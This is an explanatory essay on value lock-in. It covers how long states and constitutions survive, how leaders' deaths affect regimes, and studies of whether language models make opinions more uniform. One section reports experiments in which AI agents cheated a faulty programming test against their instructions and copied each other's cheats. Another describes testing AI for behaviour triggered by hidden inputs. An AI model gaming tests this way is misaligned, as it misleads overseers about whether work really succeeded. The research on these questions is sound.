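Some effects of propaganda last a lifetime. Using surveys from 1996 and 2006, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that Germans born in the 1920s and 1930s, who had grown up under the Nazis, had much more negative views of Jews than those born earlier or later. Radio was only one possible cause, because these children had also learned anti-Semitism at school and in the Hitler Youth. Their beliefs outlasted the regime by half a century, but the next generation was much less likely to share them. To entrench its values for longer, a regime would have to stay in power and keep teaching them.

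None of these studies measured how much longer a technology kept a regime in power. Each compared people or places under the same government. Like the plough studies, they would have missed an effect that was the same everywhere, such as an equal fear of facial recognition in every Chinese city. Such comparisons also become impossible once everyone has the technology, which is the situation that matters most over a century.

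The Nazi regime ended when Germany lost the Second World War, and East Germany's government fell after the Soviet Union stopped supporting it. These were national events, and we can learn little about how likely such events are by comparing radio reception or the number of informers between towns.

Even a useful tool might not extend a regime's life by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime still in power has a 4 percent chance of falling during the next year, which is called its hazard rate. If surveillance cut that rate by a quarter, to 3 percent, the regime's chance of lasting a century would rise from just under 2 percent to just under 5 percent. An even chance of lasting that long would require a hazard rate of about 0.7 percent. Nobody knows how much a given reduction in protest lowers the hazard rate, so estimates of how long regimes last have to come from records of when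 they ended.

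## How long states and constitutions have lasted

Researchers have recorded when premodern states and national constitutions began and ended. They use these records to calculate the hazard rate at a given age, which is the share of states reaching that age that ended within the next year. If 50 states reach age 100 and one ends within the next year, the hazard rate at age 100 is 2 percent.

A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so few people live past 100. If states aged the same way, none could last very long. If their risk of collapse fell with age, a regime that survived its first century might last for many more.

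### Premodern states

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed the lifespans of 324 states that existed between about 2000 BC and AD 1800. A state's yearly risk of falling rose steeply for its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. A 250-year-old state was more likely to fall in the next year than a 50-year-old one, but about as likely as a 500-year-old one. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a second database of 291 societies showed a similar pattern, and the average lifespan was around 200 years.

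Other researchers have found no sign of ageing. Samuel Arbesman studied 42 ancient empires and concluded that they were as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200, though a sample that small could easily hide a moderate rise in risk with age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also reports a constant risk, but for whole civilisations, which usually outlive the states within them.

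The rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found may be partly due to how their main database was built. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that to be included, a state needed institutions that could work without the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might not qualify, and historians are also less likely to have recorded it. Leaving out such kingdoms would make young states look safer than they were. Kemp also excluded 30 societies because their dates or their status as states were in doubt, including the Papal States, which lasted about eleven centuries.

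It is also hard to say when a state has ended. Kemp counts Rome's change from a republic to an empire as an ending, along with coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2024) reports that the ageing trend remained when dynasties were excluded. But an "end" in these data can still be anything from the loss of government and writing to a change of ruling elite that might have left most people under much the same laws.

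### National constitutions

Constitutions have clearer dates than states. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 of them, from every independent state except the United Kingdom between 1789 and 2006. It counts a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's own amendment rules. By 2006 governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force.

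About 7 percent of constitutions last less than two years. Half have ended by age 18, and only 19 percent last to 50. The same researchers' 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years. Constitutions last 32 years on average in Western Europe, but about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The average lifespan has also fallen, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since.

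Constitutions often end because rulers want more power. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. Mexico's 1917 constitution has kept its limit of one presidential term, and Elkins and colleagues attribute this largely to the constitution's unusual prestige.

They also found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. Ginsburg and Melton credit flexibility for the long life of Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814. The Local reports their finding that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years. But a constitution that survives through amendment may end up with very different contents, so writing values into it may not preserve them.

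### From nineteen years to a thousand

Suppose a constitution has the same hazard rate, *h*, in every year of its life. Its chance of surviving *t* years is then (1 − *h*)^*t*. Half of constitutions last at least nineteen years, so (1 − *h*)^19 = 0.5, which gives a hazard rate of about 3.6 percent. The chance of survival halves every nineteen years, and a thousand years contains nearly 53 such periods, so the chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in seven quadrillion.

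A state or constitution would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years if its annual hazard rate, *h*, were about 0.07 percent, the solution to (1 − *h*)^1000 = 0.5. That is roughly a fiftieth of the rate for constitutions. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a rate of about 0.00007 percent. Premodern states lasted 200 years on average, longer than constitutions. If that average reflected a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year, about one in 150 would have lasted a thousand years.

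These results depend heavily on assuming a constant hazard rate. *Theories and Models* describes an idea, popularised by Nassim Taleb, that the longer a human venture has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. A constitution might become safer as people grow attached to it and courts and parties come to depend on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate at age *t* is 1/(19 + *t*). Under this invented formula, half of constitutions still end by age 19, but the rate falls from about 5 percent at the start to below 1 percent by age 100.

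| Age | Chance of reaching it with a constant hazard | Chance of reaching it with the falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 16% | 28% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 7 quadrillion | 1.9% |

The actual figure at age 50, 19 percent, lies between the two, closer to the constant-hazard figure. According to a passage from the 2009 book in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the hazard rate rises until about age fifteen and then falls steadily until fifty. Few constitutions are older than that, so we can't tell from the records which column is closer to the truth over a thousand years, where the difference is enormous.

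Even if the hazard rate does fall with age, individual constitutions may not be getting stronger. Suppose half of all new constitutions have a 10 percent chance of ending each year and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average hazard rate starts at 5.5 percent and falls to about 1.1 percent after fifty years, because nearly all the fragile constitutions are gone. In this example, a ruler could not make a fragile constitution safe just by keeping it in force for a few decades.

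The hazard rate can also rise as a political system ages. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, found that in some countries the risk of change was high at first, then low, then high again as governments lost legitimacy. Some dangers have little to do with age. The Second World War and the collapse of the Soviet Union ended constitutions of all ages within a few years.

### Norms that outlast regimes

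Some laws have outlasted the governments that first enforced them. The emperor Justinian's lawyers compiled Roman law between 529 and 534. His empire fell in 1453, but by then law professors in Bologna had been teaching from the compilation for more than three centuries. Courts in parts of Germany applied a version of it until a new civil code took effect in 1900.

The Qur'an has lasted even longer as a source of law. Saudi Arabia treats it as the country's highest law and has no formal constitution, so Elkins and colleagues counted three royal decrees from 1992 as its constitution. By that count, the constitution was 14 years old in 2006. The Qur'an dates from the seventh century and has outlasted the Umayyad, Abbasid and Ottoman caliphates.

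A religion or a legal tradition can survive the loss of any one government because people in many places teach and use it. Zhu Xi's commentaries stayed on the Chinese examination syllabus under three dynasties, although no dynasty in the past two thousand years lasted much more than 300 years. But these are famous survivors, and most religions have died out. Manichaeism once had followers from the Roman Empire to China and now has almost none.

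New constitutions tend to keep much of the content of the old ones. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of constitutions and found a correlation of 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. General Pinochet's government wrote Chile's 1980 constitution to entrench authoritarian rule, and Chile kept it, with large amendments, after becoming a democracy. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions from 1844 while remaining mostly authoritarian.

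A regime can also outlast its norms. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but it gave up collective farming and most central planning. A regime's hazard rate could therefore overstate or understate how quickly its values change.

### Four causes of instability

Hazard rates show how often regimes end but not why. *AGI and Lock-in* names four things that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders and citizens, new technology, and internal rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could weaken all of them, so it matters how much past change each one accounts for.

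Foreign intervention can change a society without an invasion. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Japan, which they say almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. In the usual account, which Noel Perrin made famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543 and armies were soon using them in huge numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, restricted gun-making, and the samurai went back to the sword.

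Historians of Japan doubt much of this. David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns to protect their crops from boar and deer, and that the authorities often licensed these guns instead of confiscating them. Samurai kept studying gunnery. Armies had less use for guns mainly because Japan had almost no large-scale fighting between 1638 and the 1850s. Some Japanese experts were testing Western weapons by 1841, after hearing of Britain's victories over China. Japan is therefore a poor example of a society that renounced a technology, though it is still a good example of foreign pressure. Its weapons had fallen behind during the long peace, and the threat from abroad made that dangerous. In 1868 rebels with imported rifles overthrew the shogunate.

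Finnveden and colleagues cite agriculture as an example of a new technology. It let people live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy. Finnveden and colleagues think it probably also made people more willing to accept inequality. If so, the change was slow and uneven. Several thousand people lived at Çatalhöyük, in what is now Turkey, around 7000 BC, and archaeologists have found no palace there and little sign of a ruling class.

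Internal rebellion usually succeeds when the people a government relies on stop defending it. The Shah of Iran had one of the largest armies in the Middle East, but in February 1979 its commanders declared themselves neutral and his government collapsed within hours. Defeating forces that keep fighting is harder, but the formerly enslaved people of Saint-Domingue did it against Napoleon's army in 1803.

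States often collapse from several causes acting together. The Spaniards who conquered the Aztec empire had many thousands of local allies who wanted to end Aztec rule. Tim Kohler, who worked with Scheffer on the study of premodern states, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. Removing one cause might therefore prevent more collapses than expected, or only delay them until another trigger occurred.

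### When leaders die

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes had ended either in military defeat or when new leaders relaxed the system after a dictator died or stepped down. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who reversed many of Stalin's policies. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

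The timing of change in both countries fits this argument. But a new leader can also make a regime harsher, as Stalin did after Lenin, and North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without much liberalisation. It is also unclear how much depended on who the successor was. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), the historian Joseph Torigian says that after the Cultural Revolution the Chinese Communist Party broadly agreed on the need for drastic change. Hua Guofeng, the successor Mao had named, shared this view. Mao's death may have been necessary for reform, but many possible successors would probably have moved in the same direction.

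Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, built a statistical model from a database of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the chance of losing power (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). Authoritarian rulers typically lasted about 12 years. Without ageing, they would have lasted only about four years longer, because most of them lost power to rivals.

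In a 2018 interview, Caplan put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be in power at 80 percent. Stalin died in 1953, so this estimate implies only about a 0.3 percent chance of losing power each year over those 65 years. An average rule of 12 years implies about 8 percent. Stalin had already eliminated most rivals and was surely safer than the average dictator, but there is little evidence that anyone's risk has ever been as low as 0.3 percent a year.

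Ending ageing could still be a serious danger if a few dictators gained far more than Sandberg's average. If 90 out of 100 dictators gained nothing and the other ten gained 40 years each, the average gain would be four years, but those ten would matter most for lock-in. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that rulers with highly personal power who have been in office for 20 years mostly leave it by dying. Ageing may also matter more than it used to. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950.

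Most regimes survive a leader's natural death. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime was still in place the following year in 87 percent of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). Coups took place in 6 percent of the years in which a dictator died, compared with 32 percent when one left power in some other way (Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, Good Authority). This comparison may understate the risk a leader's death poses to a regime, because a dictator who dies in office has usually already defeated the people most likely to attempt a coup.

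Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, got around this problem by comparing successful assassinations with failed ones, since luck often decides whether a bullet or a bomb kills its target. Their data covered 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded, according to Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008). A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no such effect.

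Some of that difference could come from the failed attempts, if autocrats who survive become more repressive. An assassination may also embolden the opposition in a way that a long illness doesn't. But an earlier study by Jones and Olken (2005) found that economic growth often changed, for better or worse, after an autocrat died of natural causes or in an accident.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The Soviet regime counts as having survived Stalin's death, since the Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years. Yet within three years of his death, the government had released more than a million prisoners from the labour camps, and Khrushchev had denounced Stalin to a party congress.

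## Experiments and usage data on language models

Language models came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so it is too early to measure how long norms formed under them last. Researchers look for earlier signs instead. If AI is beginning to fix what people believe, people's opinions or writing should already be growing more alike, and the cause should be one that could persist.

### A feedback loop between users and models

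A language model learns from what people write, then answers questions from millions of people and slightly changes some of their views. Developers train the next version partly on what those people write and which answers they prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues propose that this loop could lead a whole population to settle confidently on false beliefs.

Their mathematical model has one AI and multiple users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking measurements, which are right on average but contain random errors. At every step, the users tell the AI their current estimates, and the AI reports the combined result to everyone. The users then combine that report with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the report as independent evidence, but it already contains their earlier estimates, so they count the same measurements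 again and again.

The outcome depends on trust. Let N be the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The users settle on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and eventually reach the truth if the product is 1 or less.

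Each time an old measurement travels from the users to the AI and back, its influence is multiplied by this product. If the product is 0.5, the influence halves with each trip and dies away. If the product is 2, the influence doubles with each trip, while new measurements keep arriving at a steady rate. The first few measurements, errors included, then soon outweigh everything that comes later, so early accidents decide the outcome, as in Arthur's model.

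With 100 users, the condition holds if both weights are slightly above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues consider a fairly weak requirement. But they acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI gave each of the 100 users a weight of one hundredth, the product would equal λ₂, so the condition would hold only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that users don't exchange information with each other and that the AI's only information comes from users. Its finding about false beliefs does not carry over directly to values, because the model concerns a measurable quantity and nobody can measure how much a society should value tolerance. A similar loop could still make people more certain of the values they started with.

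The same researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions on four topics, taken from a Reddit forum, such as whether a shrinking population would be good for the young. The authority summed up everyone's opinions, and each person then revised their own, trusting the authority as much as the instructions told them to. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the population started out divided, with an average near 0.5, and ended at around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

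This is weak evidence about real people because one model played every part, the instructions specified how much the agents should trust the authority, and no new facts were introduced.

### What changed in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a third-party website. They removed conversations that looked automated, used AI to list the concepts in the rest, and grouped specific concepts under broader ones in a tree. Their diversity score ranges from 0, when the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

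Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, a less capable model. A general feedback loop should have reduced diversity in both. Users may have moved some kinds of tasks from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

They found clearer results around the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If a new version passes on what it has learned from recent users, diversity should start falling faster, or rising more slowly, straight after the switch. Most other influences, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, change gradually and would not bend the trend suddenly. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards after all three switches. But for one switch, four of the six measures the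 researchers tried showed no significant fall.

A change in who was using the service could also affect the trend. For example, one of the new versions was released in June 2023, when many students were finishing their school year. To address this, the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for differences between them. All six measures pointed towards less diversity after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The main measure, which drew on 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07. The evidence for the loop is therefore weaker after accounting for changes in the mix of users.

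Even a clear result would have had other explanations. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent training data. If it writes better stories, or refuses more political questions, people may immediately start using it for different things, which would change the trend without any feedback of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred.

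The diversity score also measures which subjects people bring up, not their opinions about them. Two people who ask a chatbot to help them argue opposite sides of the abortion debate will mention many of the same concepts. A fall in the score could mean that people were discussing fewer subjects but disagreeing as much as ever.

### Two routes to uniform norms

WildChat's users all talked to the same few models, but many people may come to rely on assistants that adapt to them personally. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind simulated a society in which everyone has such an assistant.

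The simulation has 1,000 people, and a list of 60 numbers represents each person's values. Circumstances favour a particular set of values, which changes over time. At each step, a person's values move slightly at random and are also drawn towards the average values of their acquaintances, the values that suit current circumstances, and the assistant's picture of the person. That picture always lags slightly behind the person's values, because it moves only a tenth of the way towards them at each step.

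The table follows one of the 60 numbers for a person who is now at 0. The strengths are the simulation's standard settings, and the positions are invented.

| Influence | Position | Strength | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances | 0.4 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| Assistant's picture of the person | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| Current circumstances | 1 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

Apart from the random movement, this person ends the step at 0.05. The assistant has cancelled out the acquaintances' influence by pulling the person back towards an earlier position.

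When circumstances change at a steady pace, people's values lag circumstances by about (1 + α/λ)/w steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of people's values, and w is how quickly people learn from circumstances. With the standard settings, people would be 20 steps behind without assistants and 40 steps behind with them. If the assistants had five times as much influence, the gap would be 120 steps. People's values still change as fast as circumstances do, so in this case the assistants only lengthen the delay, although Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a risk of value lock-in.

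The simulation is more relevant to lock-in when it models differences between groups. Suppose circumstances favour a value of +1 for one group and −1 for another. Contact between the groups draws them together. Developers can also draw them together by training assistants to follow the company's principles as well as the user's wishes. The researchers represent those principles as a fixed point, here 0, that attracts everyone. One group then settles at w/(w + c + 2s) and the other at the same distance below zero, where w is the pull of circumstances, c is the pull of the developers' values and s is the strength of social contact. The table applies this formula with w at its standard value of 0.05.

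| Social contact (s) | Developers' pull (c) | Where the groups settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | +0.33 and −0.33 |
| 0 | 0.05 | +0.50 and −0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.25 and −0.25 |

Social contact moves the groups towards an average of what suits each of them. The developers' influence moves them towards whatever point the developers have chosen and, like a printed catechism, affects even people who never meet.

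These results follow largely from the assumptions. In the simulation, every influence draws people towards something, and more distant views pull harder. When Tomašev and colleagues considered people who ignore views very different from their own, separate clusters could survive. The strengths of the influences are not estimated from real behaviour. The basic simulation also gives everybody an assistant, and its developers never revise their principles. Nobody in it is born or dies, so the researchers regard it as reasonable only for periods shorter than a generation.

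The two-group result also involves no path dependence. The groups settle in the same places wherever they start. Norms in this model stay uniform only while assistants or contact between the groups keep pulling them together. If everyone stopped using assistants and the groups lost contact, they would drift back to +1 and −1.

History matters more if people's values also shape their circumstances, for example because governments follow public opinion. In that version, assistants slow social change itself. If the rate at which circumstances follow values were 0.05, an invented figure, circumstances would still change, at half the original pace without assistants and a third of it with them.

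### Does AI make people's writing more alike?

Only experiments can measure how strongly AI influences real people. Early experiments found that it made people's writing more uniform. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, summarises two of them. In one, argumentative essays that people wrote with a language model were less varied as a group. In the other, AI-generated ideas improved individual short stories but made them more alike.

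Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no such effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, and about 70 percent of that group did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between essays was 0.788 without access to AI, and access changed it by 0.003. The difference was also close to zero a week later, when all the students wrote another essay without AI.

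Contractor and Reyes suggest that an open-ended essay leaves room for many different answers. But short stories are open-ended too, and AI made those more alike. The way students used ChatGPT may be a better explanation. Of those with access, 56 percent asked it to explain concepts, while only 29 percent asked it to draft text. Everyone also received the same introductory reading on their subject, which may have made the essays fairly similar even without ChatGPT.

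In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the explanation based on use. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use AI. Of these, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, and their essays were about as varied as those of people without AI. The other 27 relied on AI heavily, and their essays resembled one another closely. Heavy users were also 68.9 percent more likely than people without AI to take a neutral position. But participants chose how much to use AI, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

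The same researchers avoided this problem by using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after comments from an expert, and the researchers had three AI models revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that took all the essays in much the same direction, often towards supporting self-driving cars. The models changed some conclusions even when told only to correct the grammar. Writers can reject such changes, but the heavy users in the first experiment were about as satisfied with their essays as the other participants, even though they found them less creative and less in their own voice.

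### Does AI make people's opinions more alike?

People can write a neutral essay without having become neutral, so other researchers have measured opinions directly. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. Three-quarters of them discussed the proposals, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel.

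The conversations changed people's opinions but did not bring them closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on the other. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. In earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discussed the same proposals with one another and questioned experts, the standard deviation fell by 0.13.

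This null result does not rule out that AI shifts everyone's opinions in the same direction. If every person moved one point to the left, opinions would be just as varied as before. Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models affected opinions in very similar ways, so competition between companies may not give users a wide range of influences.

The clearest sign that AI can shift many people's views in the same direction comes from web searches. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary ended up with attitudes closer to the position in the summary, especially when it was at the top of the page. A search engine that showed everyone the same summary could influence many people at once.

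AI may also change how people influence each other. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease around a grid of 25 positions for eight rounds. At each position, a participant read the neighbours' statements, chose one and rewrote it. The final variation in opinion was 0.45 when all the participants were human, 0.36 on average when all were copies of the AI model Grok, and 0.20 when half were human and half Grok.

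The low figure for the mixed group is weak evidence, because the researchers ran the human and mixed versions only once each and asked participants what the group would probably agree with, not what they themselves believed. Asking Grok for its own opinion instead raised the variation in the all-Grok version from 0.36 to 0.57, nearly as large a change as replacing half the people with AI had made.

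### How cheating spread between AI agents

AI systems increasingly work with one another, so norms could also form among them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments involving 20,111 AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions to report a task they could not complete and not to write code designed merely to pass a test.

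When Vaid had agents work alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents from the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of those that saw that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The other agents might have taken the accepted cheat as permission, but it also showed them how to pass the test. To separate these two effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the record of its acceptance. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents copied the cheat even when its approval had been reversed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

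Cheating also spread without a label of approval. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

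Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. So the spread of cheating depends on how developers have trained a model, as well as on the behavior it sees around it.

The habit also faded quickly. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training, did not change. Most of the increase in cheating disappeared without the earlier text because it depended on what each agent had in front of it.

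These experiments suggest that norms among AI systems can shift within minutes, in either direction. A bad norm might last much longer if the cheats entered a permanent shared memory or the training data for later models, though Vaid leaves this question open. Reusing the cheats in this way would create a feedback loop like the one Qiu and colleagues describe, with AI systems in place of the users.

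### Less variety and lasting values

A norm that everyone follows can still change overnight, as driving on the left did in Sweden. Reliance on a few AI models could make norms change in a similar way, because a company that revises its model's principles changes the advice that all its users receive. Less diversity might therefore make a society's values less stable, if companies often revised these principles.

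The studies of people are also much shorter than the periods that matter for lock-in. WildChat covers one year, and Contractor and Reyes followed students for about a week. To find out whether a loss of diversity lasts, researchers would need to see it build up over several versions of a model and then persist after people had switched to a different one or stopped using AI. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, run either by AI companies or with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such trials could establish whether the loop exists, but they would have to run for decades to show whether children inherit its effects.

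Researchers may eventually have no unexposed group to compare with users of language models. More than a billion people already use the models every week, according to Abdulhai and colleagues, and those who don't will read text that AI helped to write. Values would stay fixed for generations only if whoever controls the models kept the same aims through many changes of staff, owner and software. Experiments on today's users can't test that, so the case for such lasting lock-in rests on arguments about whether the goals of future AI systems could be kept from drifting.

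## The argument that AI would remove past causes of change

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that future AI systems could hold a society's values in place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers used AGI to build an institution meant to last, and armed it, the institution could pursue almost any goals for at least millions of years. It might keep all major decisions democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, or make sure that everyone revered a particular religion.

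For the argument to hold, the institution must preserve its goals in full detail, its AI systems must keep acting on those goals, and it must stop anyone else from disrupting it.

### Preserving information

Computers can copy a digital record exactly and compare the copies to correct errors. Suppose a machine stores three copies of a single bit, a 0 or a 1, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the machine goes with the majority, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies are wrong. The chance of that is about 0.03 percent (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 for exactly two wrong copies, plus 0.01³ for all three). Storing more copies lowers the chance further.

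| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |

The machine also has to repair bad copies before errors build up. If the 1 percent were a yearly risk, and the machine compared and repaired seven copies every year, it would lose the bit about once in 2.9 million years. A mind would take far more than one bit to store, but each extra pair of copies cuts the risk about thirtyfold, and error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less duplication.

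Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues cite work going back to the mathematician John von Neumann, which found that a calculation of *w* steps needs roughly *w* × log(*w*) steps once protected. A protected calculation of a trillion steps therefore needs only about twice as many steps per original step as one of a million.

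This assumes that the copies fail independently. If all seven were in one building, a single flood could destroy them, and adding an eighth there wouldn't help. The institution would therefore keep copies on different continents, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

People with identical copies of a text can still disagree about what it means, as Luther and Zwingli did at Marburg, and no one can ask the Bible's writers about gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would change this because an institution could store a mind instead of a text. The mind might be an emulation (a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain) or a purpose-built AI that had spent years asking the founders how their rules should apply in awkward cases. For example, founders who required democratic decisions might never have considered whether AI systems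 should vote. A stored mind that understood why they wanted democracy could think about the question and answer it.

But stored minds may disagree with each other. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this kind of system to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Madison and Hamilton defended the Constitution together in the *Federalist Papers*, yet by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to charter a national bank. Perfect copies would have preserved that disagreement. An institution would need some rule for choosing between them, and that rule would determine much of what the Constitution meant.

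### Keeping AI systems to their goals

An AI could not run a government without learning, and learning might change its goals. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but it does not stop new information, correctly processed, from changing the program's goals.

People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that developers could build AI that isn't subject to most of these influences, but that it would still need to learn. If an AI's goals were mixed up with its general habits of thought, as people's seem to be, learning might change those goals. The concepts behind a goal might also change. If people began living as emulations, for example, it would be hard to say whether an AI's goal of protecting human beings applied to them.

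Finnveden and colleagues' main remedy is to return repeatedly to the original stored mind. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of it, tell them the relevant facts in different orders, and let them discuss the answer. If the order affected the answer, something would be wrong. The institution would frequently reset AI systems doing routine work to a tested state. Systems that needed long experience, such as engineers, would work under less experienced copies, which would have to approve each new design. Testers would also put the systems through simulated crises and examine their internal computations.

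The tests could miss an AI that behaves badly only when it sees an input that it can recognise but its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest addressing this with closer supervision and tools for reading the AI's computations, though they are unsure how readable future systems will be. They also point out that resetting and testing minds in this way could be a serious moral wrong if AI systems have interests of their own.

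If some argument kept changing the copies' goals, the institution could keep them from encountering it. It could even stop all philosophy or all technological progress. This would sacrifice a great deal, but a government that cared only about permanence might accept that. If the institution instead let the AI systems keep thinking, the claim that almost any values could last would become doubtful. If careful moral reasoning always led to much the same conclusions, only institutions that prevented such reasoning could keep different values.

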